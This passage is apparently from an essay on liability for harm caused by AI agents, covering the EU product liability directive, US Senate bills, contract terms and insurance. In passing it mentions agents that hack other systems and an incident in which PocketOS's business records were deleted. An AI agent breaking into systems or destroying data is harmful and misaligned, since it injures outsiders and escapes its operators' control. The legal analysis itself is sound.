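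The directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. It originally applied only to products launched after 9 December, and the old directive only to those launched before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale, but not if the cause was software the manufacturer still controls, including software it can update. The maker of Matthias's robot dog could not avoid paying for the child's injuries just by saying that the dog had learned to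 gallop at home.

Outsiders have difficulty proving a defect in complex software, so the directive lets courts order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

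The directive also removes one financial advantage of blaming the operator. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it pays an injured pedestrian on the grounds that an inattentive driver contributed to the crash, although a court can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was also at fault. A company also cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

One of the defences still reflects Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. Courts will have to decide whether the "defect" in an AI agent is the particular action that surprised everyone or the agent's known tendency to do surprising things. The first reading would excuse many companies, while the second would excuse very few. Member states can remove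 the defence, within limits.

The directive does not cover some of the harms that automated systems commonly cause. Individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological damage. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use the property only for work, and for the loss of data that they do not use for work at all. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted business records, and neither could someone whose only loss was money because software wrongly refused them a loan or a benefit.

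### American bills and private contracts

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright says the act could expose both the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack other systems. Senators pressing for such liability argued that it would give companies more reason to combat attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people bring federal claims for harm the systems cause, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

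The civil part of the Hawley-Murphy proposal is easier to justify than the criminal part, because making a careful company pay for its agent's damage is a way of dividing costs, while convicting its managers blames them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, and that punishing people without these can be unfair and hard to enforce. How fair and enforceable the criminal part is will depend largely on what prosecutors would have to prove about the people in charge.

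Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can determine which company ultimately pays, but it normally cannot stop an outsider from suing the provider, because the outsider never agreed to it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability. This would matter most to small customers, who cannot inspect the AI model or negotiate the terms.

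Insurance can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, as Matthias noted. It can also make systems safer if the insurer inspects them, as the Manchester Steam Users' Association did with boilers. But insurers have little experience of claims about AI agents. Some are excluding AI incidents when they renew general liability policies, according to Bodaty's *As AI-Agent Liability Lands on Deployers* (2026). That is a press release from a company that sells software for recording human approvals, so it is weak evidence of how common the exclusions are. If such exclusions become common, a victim could win a case against a small firm that has no money to pay.

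### What money does not settle

Even full compensation can leave the victims without an explanation. Uber settled privately with members of Elaine Herzberg's family, which spared both sides a trial but meant that no civil court examined the company's decisions. The public knows about those decisions mainly because the NTSB investigated them separately. A company can also treat compensation as a running cost and leave the fault in place, like the owner of the delivery robots who found it cheaper to pay for injuries than to add a sensor.

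A payment also does not establish that anyone did wrong. That is appropriate after a true accident, but it can let officials or managers evade responsibility if they ignored warnings. People who have lost a relative often want someone to admit fault or face punishment. If the institution offers only money, the operator may be the easiest person to accuse.

An explanation can also change how much the victims receive. The Robodebt claimants won a second, much larger settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence that let them reopen the case.
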